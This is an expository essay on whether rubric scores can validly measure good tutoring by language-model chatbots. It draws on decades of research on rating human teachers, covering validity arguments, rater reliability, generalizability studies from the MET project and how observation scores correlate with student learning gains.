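# Can Good Tutoring by Language Models Be Measured Validly?

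## What it means to measure good tutoring

A language-model tutor is a chatbot that teaches by conversation. A learner types a question or an attempted solution, and the model replies with an explanation, a hint or a question. Developers and researchers mostly judge such tutors with a rubric, a written set of criteria that a rater uses to score a lesson, a conversation or a single reply. The rater may be a trained person or another language model, known as a model judge. Schools have rated human teachers in much the same way for decades, and education researchers have developed a good deal of theory about what conclusions such ratings can support.

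Suppose a student solving 2(x + 3) = 14 multiplies out the bracket wrongly, writes 2x + 3 = 14 and gets x = 5.5. One tutor replies that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the equation becomes 2x + 6 = 14 and x is 4. Another tutor asks the student to put x = 1 into 2(x + 3) and 2x + 3 and see whether the results match. They don't, since the first gives 8 and the second gives 5. A rater whose rubric rewards guiding over telling will give the second tutor a higher score.

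That higher score may mean only that this reply was better teaching than the other one. It may also mean that the tutor usually teaches this way, or that its students will later solve more equations without help. Someone buying software for a school will want to read the score as a guide to which tutor to choose. Evidence for one of these interpretations may give very little support to another.

### Good teaching and successful teaching

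In 2005 Gary Fenstermacher and Virginia Richardson distinguished good teaching from successful teaching. Berliner (2005) quotes their definitions in *The Near Impossibility of Testing for Teacher Quality*. Teaching is good when the content meets the standards of its discipline and the methods suit the learner's age, are morally defensible and aim to make the learner more competent. Teaching is successful when the learner acquires the content to an acceptable level. Berliner compares good teaching to hand-washing by physicians and waiters, which people expect of anyone in the job. Following Fenstermacher and Richardson, he says good teaching includes logical acts such as explaining and correcting, psychological acts such as encouraging, and moral acts such as being honest and fair.

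Good teaching and successful teaching can each occur without the other. Ronfeldt and Truwit, in *Considerations for Use of Teaching Quality Measures*, give the example of someone who effectively teaches a child to pick pockets, which is successful teaching but plainly not good. Good teaching can also fail to produce learning, because learning depends on much that the teacher doesn't control. Fenstermacher and Richardson name the learner's own willingness and effort, a supportive school and community, and enough time, facilities and resources. Larry Cuban, a former school superintendent, concludes in *A Significant Error That Policymakers Commit* that good teaching is only one of four ingredients of good learning, and that policymakers who treat good and successful teaching as the same overlook the other three. If the algebra student ignores the guiding question and closes the window, that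 doesn't make it a bad question.

Whether a tutor's question is good depends partly on whose norms apply. Berliner, drawing on Robin Alexander's comparison of schooling across countries, notes that a high-quality teacher in India does not let students ask questions, while many American classes expect students to ask them. A rubric that rewards dialogue therefore reflects a view about how people ought to teach. Educators can argue for or against that view, but test results alone won't settle the disagreement. Whether guiding questions lead to more learning than worked answers, however, is a factual question that expert agreement about good practice cannot settle.

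Measurement researchers now define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score, so a rubric may be valid for one claim and not for another. To claim that a tutor follows good practice, a developer needs evidence that experienced teachers accept the criteria and that raters apply them as intended. To claim that students learn more from the tutor, the developer needs evidence about learning gain, which is the change in a learner's unaided test performance from before tutoring to after it. A rubric could be fully valid for the claim about practice even if its scores had no relation to learning gain.

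Berliner thought that a high-quality teacher both follows good practice and gets students to learn, and he was pessimistic about measuring either. He thought the measures of student learning then available had too many statistical problems to be acceptable. Judging good practice properly would require discerning observers to spend long periods in real classrooms, which is expensive and might still produce reliabilities too low for a state to defend easily.

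### Four inferences between a performance and a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a way to separate such claims. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he observed that the literature gave far more guidance on how to collect validity evidence than on which evidence a particular case needs. He proposed writing out the intended interpretation as an argument and using its steps to decide what to test. The later form of the approach usually has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. In *Validating Arguments for Observational Instruments* (2012), Hill, Charalambous and colleagues listed the assumptions behind each step for the Mathematical Quality of Instruction, a rubric for videotaped mathematics lessons. Most of these assumptions also apply to a tutoring chatbot.

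Scoring is the inference from a performance to a number. It assumes that raters understand each criterion as intended, apply it consistently and do not favor some teachers over others who behave in the same way. In the algebra example, the inference fails if one rater treats "try x = 1" as guidance and another thinks it gives the method away. Trained raters also disagree in this way. *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (Hill, Charalambous and Kraft, 2012) found that differences in raters' overall severity accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores on a criterion for mathematical explanations. Interviews afterwards showed that the raters had read the criterion differently. *An Argument Approach to Observation Protocol Validity* (Bell, Gitomer and colleagues, 2012) built a similar argument for another rubric with data from 82 algebra classrooms, and also found only limited support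 for the assumption that raters use the criteria consistently and accurately.

Generalization means treating the score as an estimate of the tutor's average over all the lessons and raters that could have been sampled. If a tutor asks a guiding question in one conversation but gives away answers in the next five, an accurate score for the first conversation misrepresents how the tutor usually behaves.

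Extrapolation extends the claim from the stable average to the outcome people care about, which here is learning. Berliner describes a clear failure of extrapolation. The Educational Testing Service tried many times to show that its National Teacher Examination predicted ratings of teachers' competence or their students' achievement, but a 1987 review found no such predictive power. The questions appeared to be about good classroom teaching. Written tests of this kind are also highly reliable, so generalization was not the problem.

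The decision inference goes from the score to an action. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, treats the whole process as a way to reach a defensible decision about the person being assessed. Decisions can be wrong even when the scores are sound. Arizona used a test of professional knowledge to certify new teachers, and 95% of applicants passed on the first attempt. Berliner suspected that the state kept the pass mark low because it had only about 1.1 teachers available for each job. Similarly, a school might correctly learn that one software tutor teaches slightly better on average and still be wrong to buy it, if the difference is too small to justify the price or the weakest students do worse with it.

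Each step in this chain depends on the earlier ones. If raters can't agree on what counts as a guiding question, there is no stable average to relate to learning. But even excellent scoring and generalization don't make extrapolation any more certain, so it has to be tested separately.

### Reliability and where the error comes from

Generalization is the inference with the most mathematics behind it. The basic model, as Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, set it out, treats any observed score as a true score plus an error. "True" has a narrow meaning here. It is the average that a teacher would receive over endless repetitions of the same rating procedure, and it needn't be the teacher's real quality in any deeper sense. Reliability is then a ratio of variances:

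reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0 means that the differences between scores are entirely noise, and a reliability of 1 means that the same differences would appear with other raters, lessons or occasions. Because the numerator is the variation between teachers, reliability depends on who is in the sample. If ten tutors are all equally good, even excellent raters will produce scores with a reliability of 0.

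The simple model puts all error into one term, although a score can be off because the lesson was unusual, because the rater was harsh, or because that rater dislikes that teacher's style. A generalizability study separates these sources. When every rater scores every lesson and each teacher gives different lessons, the model is:

score = overall mean + teacher + lesson + rater + (teacher × rater) + residual

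Each term after the mean is a deviation with its own variance, which the analyst estimates from the data. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft did this with eight middle-school mathematics teachers, three videotaped lessons from each, and nine raters who had passed a certification exam. Because the sample is small, the numbers serve better as an illustration than as estimates for teachers in general. For "richness", the depth of the mathematics in a lesson, the variance divided as follows.

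| Source of variation | What it reflects | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Lasting differences between teachers | 42.5% |
| Lesson | Some of a teacher's lessons are richer than others | 10.5% |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher with everyone | 6.2% |
| Teacher × rater | Some raters are harsher with particular teachers | 7.8% |
| Residual | A rater's reaction to one particular lesson, plus random error | 33.0% |

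These shares feed into a decision study, which calculates how reliable a score would be with more raters or more lessons. If the purpose is to rank teachers and the same raters judge all of them, general harshness affects everyone equally and drops out. The remaining error variance is:

error variance = lesson ÷ (number of lessons) + (teacher × rater) ÷ (number of raters) + residual ÷ (lessons × raters)

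With one lesson and one rater, the reliability for richness is 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 10.5 + 7.8 + 33.0), or 0.45. With three lessons and two raters per lesson, it rises to 0.77.

Rater harshness matters again when teachers are judged against a fixed standard, because a teacher may fail just for being assigned a severe rater. In the same study, the three-lesson, two-rater design had a reliability of 0.81 for ranking teachers on how far their students took part in mathematical reasoning, but 0.60 for judging teachers against a standard on the same measure. Anyone who rates tutoring software faces the same gap between judging that one tutor is better than another and judging that a tutor is good enough to release.

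Many rating projects report none of this and give only the percentage of cases in which two raters assign the same score. Hill and colleagues show that this percentage can be very misleading. Their raters agreed 83% of the time on whether teachers developed generalizations from examples, yet differences between teachers accounted for none of the variance in those scores. Raters agreed only 55% of the time on the use of mathematical language, but differences between teachers accounted for more than 40% of the variance. Teachers probably developed generalizations so rarely that most of the agreement came from both raters recording that the teacher had not done so. A tutoring rubric with a criterion for a rare blunder could likewise produce high agreement without distinguishing between tutors.

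### What more ratings can buy

When the errors in repeated ratings are independent of one another, averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k ratings = (k × reliability of one rating) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one rating)

Ganimian and colleagues report that single classroom observations in earlier research had an average reliability of 0.39. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, four independent ratings together have a reliability of 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 0.73. Each additional rating adds less and less, and reaching 0.90 would take fourteen ratings in all.

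The formula's prediction holds only if the ratings are independent. For the richness scores in the table above, a single rating has a reliability of 0.45, and the formula predicts 0.77 for four. A school would get 0.77 if four raters each scored a different lesson by every teacher. If one rater scores all four lessons, the reliability is 0.69, because that rater's fondness for a particular teacher doesn't average out. If four raters all score the same lesson, it is 0.67, because they all see the same unusually good or bad day. With only one lesson per teacher, reliability cannot exceed 0.80, however many raters score it.

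### Relating ratings to learning

To check whether ratings extrapolate to learning, researchers need a separate measure of learning. For schoolteachers the usual one is the value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher raised students' test results beyond what their earlier results and background predict. The analyst predicts each student's score this year from last year's score and characteristics such as family income, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the class. If a class of 25 does 3 points better than predicted on average, the teacher's estimate is about +3. The differences between teachers can be substantial. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft cite a 2006 analysis in which students of a top-quarter teacher ended up 10 percentile points ahead of students of a bottom-quarter teacher, after allowing for where they had started. But Opfer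 points out that value-added scores do not explain how a teacher raised results, so they offer little guidance on what to improve. Ganimian and colleagues note that different tests can give conflicting results for the same teacher, and that some models show teachers affecting their students' scores from the year before they met. Teachers cannot have affected those scores, which suggests that the models' estimates reflect differences in which students a teacher receives as well as differences in teaching.

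Value-added scores are noisy too, and noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. This weakening is called attenuation, and its size follows from the two reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome)

If the true correlation between teaching quality and learning is 0.50, the ratings have a reliability of 0.40, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will be about 0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.50), or 0.22. Squaring the correlations, the ratings would seem to account for 5% of the variation in learning, when the real figure is 25%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.45. Replacing each single rating with the average of four independent ones would raise the observed correlation from 0.22 to about 0.30.

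A weak correlation between rubric scores and learning is ambiguous until someone has measured the reliability of both. The rubric may be a noisy measure of something that matters a lot for learning, or a precise measure of something that has little to do with it. More ratings would help in the first case but waste money in the second.

Correcting an observed correlation upward with this formula requires care because the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They may well be related when an observer watches the same class whose test results go into the value-added score. An unusually cooperative class can make a teacher look better on both measures, which makes the observed correlation partly an artifact. The corrected figure also describes ratings without error, and real ratings always contain some. For a school that must choose between two tutors using one rating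 each, the relevant correlation is 0.22.

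## How consistently trained observers rate teachers

The error in a rating depends on the wording of the rubric, who the raters are, how well they learned to apply the criteria and how many lessons they watch. Hill and colleagues therefore think it misleading to speak of the reliability of a rubric. They attribute reliability to the whole "observational system": the rubric, the choice of raters, their training and certification, and the plan for who scores what.

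### How an observation system works

Much of the evidence comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded and which collected videos of lessons from volunteer teachers in American cities. Kane and Staiger (2012), in *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, used these videos to compare five rubrics. (This is the economist Thomas Kane, not Michael Kane, who developed the validity argument.)

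Charlotte Danielson's Framework for Teaching applies to any academic subject. Raters in the project used it to score eight aspects of a lesson, such as questioning and managing student behavior, on a four-point scale. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), from the University of Virginia, focuses on how teachers and students interact and has twelve scores, each on a seven-point scale. The project also used a short version of the Mathematical Quality of Instruction, with six scores, each on a three-point scale. The other two rubrics were PLATO, for English lessons, and UTOP, for mathematics and science.

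All of these instruments require raters to use judgment rather than tick off a checklist. Under the Framework for Teaching, for example, a teacher's questioning rates higher when the questions make students reveal their reasoning instead of just answering yes or no, when students get time to think, and when many of them take part. The rater has to weigh all of this and choose one number.

More than 900 people trained as raters, and most had taught for at least six years. The training took 17 to 25 hours, mostly online. Trainees studied example videos for each score level, practiced, and then took a certification test on videos that experts had already scored. To pass on the Framework for Teaching, they had to match the experts exactly on at least half of the scores and be two or more points off on no more than a quarter. For CLASS, 70% of their scores had to fall within one point of the experts'.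 About 83% of trainees passed on the Framework for Teaching within two attempts, but only 56% on the mathematics rubric. Those who failed did not score lessons for the project. A school district that relies on its principals as observers can't exclude the ones who fail.

The checks continued after certification. At the start of each shift, raters scored a few more pre-scored videos, a step called calibration, and anyone who failed twice could not score that day. This happened about 9% of the time. Supervisors also mixed pre-scored videos in with the ordinary ones without telling raters which they were.

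Video makes all this easier, because any number of raters can watch the same lesson and none of them needs to know the teacher. But a live observer may see and hear more. Raters using the mathematics rubric reported trouble reading the board in about 20% of videos, although different raters rarely reported it for the same videos.

### What a single observation is worth

Kane and Staiger analyzed 7,491 videos from 1,333 teachers of grades 4 to 8. Raters scored every video with at least three rubrics, which produced more than 22,000 scores. The table shows how much of the variance in overall scores came from each source, and how reliable a teacher's average would be if a different rater scored each lesson. "Class" refers to differences between groups of students taught by the same teacher.

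| Rubric | Teacher | Class | Lesson | Rater | Residual | Reliability, 1 lesson | Reliability, 4 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching | 37% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| PLATO | 34% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 36% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| CLASS | 31% | 0% | 27% | 8% | 34% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| UTOP | 30% | 0% | 15% | 3% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Mathematical Quality of Instruction | 14% | 0% | 26% | 13% | 48% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

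On every rubric, most of the variance in a single score did not reflect lasting differences between teachers. Differences in raters' overall harshness accounted for a fairly small share, which suggests that training can limit them. The residual, which includes raters' different reactions to the same lesson, was much larger.

Two teachers whose true averages differ by one standard deviation are fairly far apart. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one rating of each teacher, with a reliability of 0.37, will put the better one ahead about 71% of the time. Using four lessons and four raters, which raises the reliability to 0.65, increases this to about 83%, leaving about a 17% chance of ranking the two the wrong way round.

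Scores on individual criteria were usually less reliable than the overall scores. On the Framework for Teaching, one observation had a reliability of 0.33 for managing student behavior and 0.15 for questioning. Four observations raised the reliability for questioning to only 0.38. Presumably, raters can see more easily whether a class is orderly than whether a question makes students think.

The mathematics rubric shows how much scores can depend on the way a rubric is used. Differences between teachers accounted for 42.5% of the variance in scores for mathematical richness in the small study by Hill and colleagues, but 8% in the MET project. Hill and colleagues had picked eight teachers with different levels of mathematical knowledge, which probably increased the differences between them. Their nine raters trained for two days, watched whole lessons and gave five separate scores for richness,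 which the researchers averaged. The MET raters trained online, watched only the first 30 minutes of each lesson and used the short version of the rubric. It's impossible to tell which of these differences between the studies mattered most.

### Why agreement between raters isn't enough

In Hill and colleagues' study, raters agreed most often, 85% of the time, on the criterion for major mathematical errors. It had the same weakness as the criterion for developing generalizations, because differences between teachers made up only 13% of the variance. Two raters who each reported a major error in 10% of lessons, chosen at random without watching them, would still agree on 82% of lessons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

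Even when raters really agree about a lesson, their scores are weak evidence of how the teacher usually teaches. If CLASS raters never disagreed, the rater and residual shares in the table would disappear, but the reliability of one observation would still be only 31 ÷ (31 + 27), or 0.53, because the same teacher does better in some lessons than in others. A district that observes one lesson a year therefore couldn't raise reliability above 0.53 by improving rater agreement.

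Kane and Staiger add that treating agreement as the goal would encourage districts to measure whatever takes the least judgment, such as whether the teacher wrote the lesson's objective on the board. Raters would agree almost perfectly about that, but few people would call it a measure of good teaching.

### More lessons or more raters?

To compare scoring plans, Kane and Staiger used a decision-study formula that also counts differences between classes and raters' general harshness as error:

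reliability = teacher ÷ (teacher + class ÷ classes + lesson ÷ lessons + rater ÷ raters + residual ÷ total scores)

For the Framework for Teaching, with four lessons from one class and a different rater for each lesson, this gives 37 ÷ (37 + 4 + 10/4 + 6/4 + 43/4), or 0.66. The published figure is 0.67, presumably because the percentages in the table are rounded. The same calculation gives these results for other plans.

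| Plan | Framework for Teaching | CLASS |
|---|---|---|
| One lesson, one rater | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| One lesson, four raters | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Four lessons, one rater for all of them | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Four lessons, a different rater for each | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The last three plans each require four scores, so they take the same amount of viewing time. Spreading the scores over four lessons raises reliability a lot on CLASS, where teachers vary more from lesson to lesson. Using a different rater for each lesson raises it further, but requires training more people and, with live observation, may require more travel.

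These figures probably overstate the reliability of the plan with a single rater. Kane and Staiger's breakdown has no separate term for a rater's lasting fondness for a particular teacher, so any such bias falls into the residual. The formula divides the residual by four even when the same person scores all four lessons, though the bias would not average out in that case.

Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, studied this problem with the people who normally observe teachers. In Hillsborough County, Florida, 67 teachers volunteered videos of their lessons. The observers were 53 principals or assistant principals and 76 peer observers, teachers on leave from the classroom to observe colleagues across the district. Each observer scored 24 lessons with the district's version of the Framework for Teaching, for a total of more than 3,000 scores.

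The MET project's study summary, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), reports a reliability of 0.51 when one administrator from the teacher's own school scored one lesson. Reliability rose to 0.58 when the same administrator scored a second lesson, and to 0.67 when another administrator from the school scored the second lesson instead.

Those figures are enough for a rough estimate of where the error came from. Differences between teachers account for 51% of the variance in a single score. The small gain from a second lesson with the same administrator implies that error specific to the lesson makes up about 24%. The remaining 25% stays with the administrator from one lesson to the next:

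two lessons, same administrator = 51 ÷ (51 + 25 + 24/2) = 0.58

two lessons, two administrators = 51 ÷ (51 + 25/2 + 24/2) = 0.68

The second result is close to the reported 0.67. On this estimate, the reliability of one administrator's ratings could not exceed 51 ÷ (51 + 25), or 0.67, however many of a teacher's lessons the administrator watched. Two administrators who watched one lesson each would reach about the same figure. In Hillsborough, then, averaging over more observers was clearly the most efficient way to raise reliability.

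Observers also don't have to watch every lesson in full. Scores from the first 15 minutes were about 60% as reliable as scores from a full lesson and took a third of the time. One full observation by an administrator plus 15 minutes from each of three peer observers gave a reliability of 0.67. When the administrator instead watched a second full lesson, which took the same extra time, reliability was 0.58. The MET project still recommends at least one or two full observations, because some things on the rubric often don't happen in the first 15 minutes. Hill and colleagues found that watching only the first 30 minutes didn't harm scores for richness but lowered reliability for student participation from 0.81 to 0.68, with three lessons and two raters per lesson. Perhaps students mostly contribute their own ideas later in the lesson.

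These estimates are uncertain, and none of them transfers exactly to another district. *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015) shows how the width of a reliability estimate's confidence interval depends on how many classrooms, raters and items the researchers sampled. With eight or even 67 teachers, a small difference in reliability between two scoring plans may be due to chance.

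### Scores in the middle and generous principals

In 2008, before it took part in the MET project, Hillsborough County reviewed its evaluations of 12,000 teachers. Von Frank (2011) reports that more than 99% were rated satisfactory or outstanding, and that nearly half of the high school teachers had perfect scores. In Ho and Kane's study, scores were no longer concentrated at the top, but observers rarely used the highest or lowest of the four categories.

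This may be because principals want to avoid conflict with their staff. Grissom and Loeb (2017) found some support for this explanation in another large urban district. They compared principals' official evaluations with ratings the same principals gave researchers privately. Both were quite positive, but the principals used the low categories much more in private. Many teachers they privately rated ineffective had official ratings of "effective" or "highly effective".

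But awkwardness can't be the whole explanation. The MET raters had no relationship with the teachers and nothing depended on their scores, yet they gave a 2 or a 3 for managing student behavior in 93% of lessons and the top score for questioning in only about 1%. Either very good and very bad lessons are rare, or raters avoid the ends of a scale even when their scores have no consequences.

Scores in a narrow range can still carry information. In Grissom and Loeb's data, a teacher might receive only 3s and 4s, but the pattern of those scores correlated at 0.55 with the principal's private ratings, as Education Next's *Do Principals Really Think All Teachers are Effective?* explains. The scores were more useful for ranking teachers than for deciding whether any fell below an acceptable standard.

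Ho and Kane found that administrators rated their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peer observers did, but ranked them similarly. The administrators distinguished more sharply between teachers than the peer observers did, which made their scores more reliable. Letting teachers choose which videos to submit also raised the average score but left the order of teachers much the same.

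A general bonus of this kind is harmless when a principal compares two teachers in one school, but it matters when a district compares teachers across schools. Hill and colleagues point out that if principals rate only their own staff, no two principals score the same teacher, so nobody can tell whether a school's high ratings come from a generous principal or from good teachers.

Other researchers worry more about principals' ratings than Ho and Kane's results would suggest. *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (Brookings Institution, 2016) concludes that outside observers' ratings are more valid than school administrators', and recommends that an outsider observe each teacher at least once a year. *Classroom Observations*, from the American Institutes for Research, quotes the reason: outsiders' ratings better predicted teachers' value-added scores in the following year. The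 disagreement may arise because Ho and Kane's administrators scored videos for a study, with no consequences for anyone. Even those who didn't inflate their scores there might do so in an official evaluation.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

An error that every rating shares will survive any number of lessons, and it may even make the scores look more reliable.

Ho and Kane found that when an observer formed a good or bad impression of a teacher in the first few videos, that impression tended to carry over to later ones. Adding observers helps reduce this problem, as long as they form their impressions separately.

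A rater's general impression of a lesson can also influence the score on each criterion, which researchers call a halo effect. Kane and Staiger found that raters tended to score a teacher high or low on everything. On the Framework for Teaching, a simple average of all eight criteria accounted for 91% of the differences between teachers on the separate criteria, compared with 46% for the equivalent average on the mathematics rubric. Raters gave identical scores in 74% of lessons for managing student behavior and managing classroom procedures, which are similar skills. But even the scores for managing behavior and questioning, which seem quite different, were two or more points apart in only 7% of lessons.

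This pattern doesn't prove a halo effect, because teachers who are good at one thing may also be good at others. Kane and Staiger could not settle the question, but they found that teachers who scored well on the Framework for Teaching with one class also tended to score well on CLASS with another class, so the general impression was not peculiar to one rater. However, different raters could be reacting to the same irrelevant trait, such as a confident manner, in which case adding raters would not help. Kane and Staiger suggest having each observer specialize in a few criteria, so that nobody has to keep track of all of them at once.

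Raters' standards can also change over time, even after they pass a certification test, which researchers call rater drift. Raters who had already qualified on the secondary-school version of CLASS failed daily calibration on 17% of occasions, even with a second try. A failed calibration could just be a bad day, but if raters steadily become harsher, teachers whose lessons are scored late will get lower scores than those whose lessons are scored early. Averaging four of a teacher's lessons won't correct this if they are all scored in the same late week. Shuffling the videos turns much of the drift into random error, which averaging can reduce.

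A harder problem is that observers tend to give lower ratings to teachers whose students arrive with lower achievement, perhaps because good discussions are easier to lead when students already know the material. Brookings recommends adjusting observation scores for the makeup of the class, as value-added models already do.

The MET results can understate this problem. The class accounted for at most 4% of the variance in overall scores, but that figure compares only different classes taught by the same teacher. If most students in a school are behind, a teacher there will lose a similar number of points in every class. The analysis then counts this penalty as a lasting difference between teachers, which raises the reliability. Adding more lessons or raters won't reduce the penalty. Adjusting for students' earlier results can remove it, but if weaker teachers really do end up with weaker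 classes, the adjustment will also hide some real differences in teaching.

### When low reliability is good enough

Kane and Staiger respond to worries about reliability by arguing that how reliable a score must be depends on its use. They want high reliability and several observations when a district decides whether to promote or keep a teacher. They think one observation might be enough for giving suggestions to an experienced teacher, since a poor suggestion does much less harm than a wrongful dismissal.

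Low reliability also matters less for averages over many teachers. With a reliability of 0.37, a single score typically misses a teacher's true average by about 0.8 standard deviations. If a district averages one score from each of 100 teachers and the errors are independent, the result will miss the group's true average by only about 0.08 standard deviations. So the district could learn whether a training program had improved teaching overall while knowing very little about any particular teacher. This wouldn't work if the same generous principal had rated everyone, or if the teachers in the program had easier classes than the others.

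There is some evidence that feedback from these rubrics is useful despite the noise. Kane and Staiger cite one study in which coaching with CLASS improved students' achievement, and another in which feedback from the Framework for Teaching did. But feedback usually concerns particular skills, whose scores are often the least reliable. After one visit, an observer can fairly tell a teacher that they didn't give a particular student time to answer. But with a reliability of 0.15 for questioning, one visit is very weak evidence that the teacher does this across their lessons.

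## How well observed teaching predicts what students learn

A district could average enough observations to rank its teachers reliably and still not know whether students learn more from the top-ranked teachers. To find out, researchers have mostly compared observation scores with value-added scores. They have also asked experts to guess which teachers raise test results the most, and in one large study they randomly assigned classes to teachers.

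### Correlations in the Measures of Effective Teaching data

Kane and Staiger report the MET project's main correlations between observation scores and test gains in *Initial Year 2 Findings from the Measures of Effective Teaching Project*. They always compared a teacher's observation scores from one group of students with the test gains of another group the same teacher taught, so that one unusually rowdy or cooperative class could not affect both measures. Many middle school teachers had two classes in the study, which allowed a comparison within the same year. They also compared observation scores with the test gains of the teacher's students in the previous year.

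The table shows the results for math. The last column gives the difference in student gains between top-quarter and bottom-quarter teachers, in standard deviations of student test scores. The researchers sorted teachers by their observation scores in one class and compared the gains of another class.

| Rubric | Correlation with gains in another class | Correlation with gains in the previous year | Gap between top and bottom quarter |
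|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Framework for Teaching | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| UTOP | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Mathematical Quality of Instruction | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

All these relationships are positive, and all the gaps are statistically significant. The UTOP figure of 0.27 comes from a separate sample of about 250 teachers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The relationships are even weaker in English, where Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, put the correlations with the previous year's gains at 0.06 to 0.08.

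A correlation of 0.13 helps little in choosing between two teachers. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the teacher with the higher Framework for Teaching score will also have the larger math gains in another class about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a teacher picked by coin toss.

Average differences between groups of teachers look somewhat better. *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* reports that students of teachers in the top quarter on this rubric learned the equivalent of 2.7 more months of schooling in math, and 0.6 more in English, than students of teachers in the bottom quarter, counting a quarter of a standard deviation as a nine-month school year. In math, the difference was about half a month between teachers with at least 12 years of experience and those with three or fewer, and about one month between teachers with and without a master's degree. Observation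 scores were therefore at least more informative in math than experience and degrees, which school systems commonly use to set pay.

### Which parts of teaching predicted best

Overall scores may hide differences between the skills a rubric covers. Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the MET data for the US Department of Education in *The content, predictive power, and potential bias*, sorting the contents of the five rubrics into ten dimensions of teaching. For the seven dimensions with scores from more than one rubric, they averaged the scores, correlated the averages with teachers' value-added scores from other students, and corrected the results for noise in the value-added scores.

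Classroom management had the highest correlation (0.28), followed by students' intellectual engagement with the content (0.22) and feedback and assessment (0.20). A supportive environment and lesson structure each had a correlation of 0.18. The lowest correlations were for language and discourse (0.14), which includes questioning, and content understanding (0.13), which includes the accuracy and depth of the teacher's explanations.

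Gill and colleagues did not correct for noise in the observation scores, so they warn that classroom management may correlate more strongly with learning than language and discourse does simply because management is easier to rate precisely. Reliabilities from the MET project allow a rough check. With four lessons, scores on the Framework for Teaching had a reliability of 0.59 for managing student behavior and 0.38 for questioning. If the two skills were equally related to learning, the difference in reliability would make the correlation for management about 1.25 times as large (√(0.59 ÷ 0.38)). The observed correlation for management was twice as large as the one for language and discourse. Unequal noise therefore probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, though the dimensions also draw on other rubrics with different reliabilities.

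The order of the correlations also changes with subject and grade. In English in grades 4 and 5, the uncorrected correlation was 0.19 for feedback and assessment, 0.14 for management and 0.01 for content understanding. In English in grades 6 to 9, the correlation for feedback and assessment fell to 0.08.

The comparison between rubrics is harder to interpret, because the correction raises correlations much more for some groups of teachers than for others. In grades 6 to 9, math value-added scores from two successive years correlated at only 0.20, so the correction more than doubles a correlation. In grades 4 and 5 they correlated at 0.61, so it adds less than a third. Averaged over dimensions, the corrected correlations were 0.40 for UTOP, 0.19 for the Framework for Teaching, 0.15 for PLATO, 0.13 for CLASS and 0.10 for the Mathematical Quality of Instruction. UTOP also led before the correction,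 but only by 0.19 to 0.11 over the Framework for Teaching. Because UTOP was used only in math, much of its lead may come from the size of the correction.

### Can experts recognize effective teachers?

*Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?* (Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu, 2011) reports three experiments on whether experts can identify effective teachers by weighing everything in a lesson instead of scoring it on a rubric. Judges watched teachers whose record of raising achievement the researchers already knew, under conditions that became more favorable with each experiment. The judges agreed closely with one another but were poor at identifying the effective teachers, and experience did not help. A few items about instruction, from an established rubric, did predict effectiveness. The judges seem to have shared an idea of good teaching that had little to do with test gains.

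Hill, Blazar and colleagues (2013), in *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction*, gave experts much more information. They ranked fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in three districts by value-added scores based on at least three years of test results. In each district, they randomly chose three teachers from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths, 27 in all. They left out the second and fourth fifths to make the differences easier to see.

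Twelve trained raters worked in three groups, one per district, without knowing the teachers' value-added scores. They watched at least five lessons by every teacher, usually with three raters per lesson. They scored each lesson on criteria the team had developed in an earlier round of viewing, while looking for features that might explain high and low value-added scores. Each group then discussed its nine teachers, predicted which fifth each belonged to and ranked them from best to worst.

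After watching five or more hours of video, the groups placed 14 of the 27 teachers correctly, while random guessing would have placed about nine correctly. But they also rated seven teachers at the wrong extreme, calling a top-fifth teacher low or a bottom-fifth teacher high. That was no better than chance, since random guessing would have produced about six such errors.

| District | Teachers placed correctly | Placed at the wrong extreme | Correlation between the two rankings |
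|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 of 9 | 3 | −0.47 |
| G | 5 of 9 | 4 | 0.02 |
| R | 7 of 9 | 0 | 0.66 |

With nine teachers per district, chance could account for much of the difference between these correlations, but the raters' notes also suggest some reasons for it. In District R, several teachers made mathematical errors, lost control of the class or spent lessons on games with little mathematics in them, and the raters correctly placed them at the bottom. In District B, where the quality of instruction varied most, the raters often had to weigh a teacher's strengths against their weaknesses. One teacher encouraged students to explain their thinking but was imprecise about definitions, and one rater put this teacher in the top fifth while another chose the bottom fifth. The group settled such disagreements by looking at how far students investigated mathematics for themselves, and its ranking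 correlated negatively with the value-added scores.

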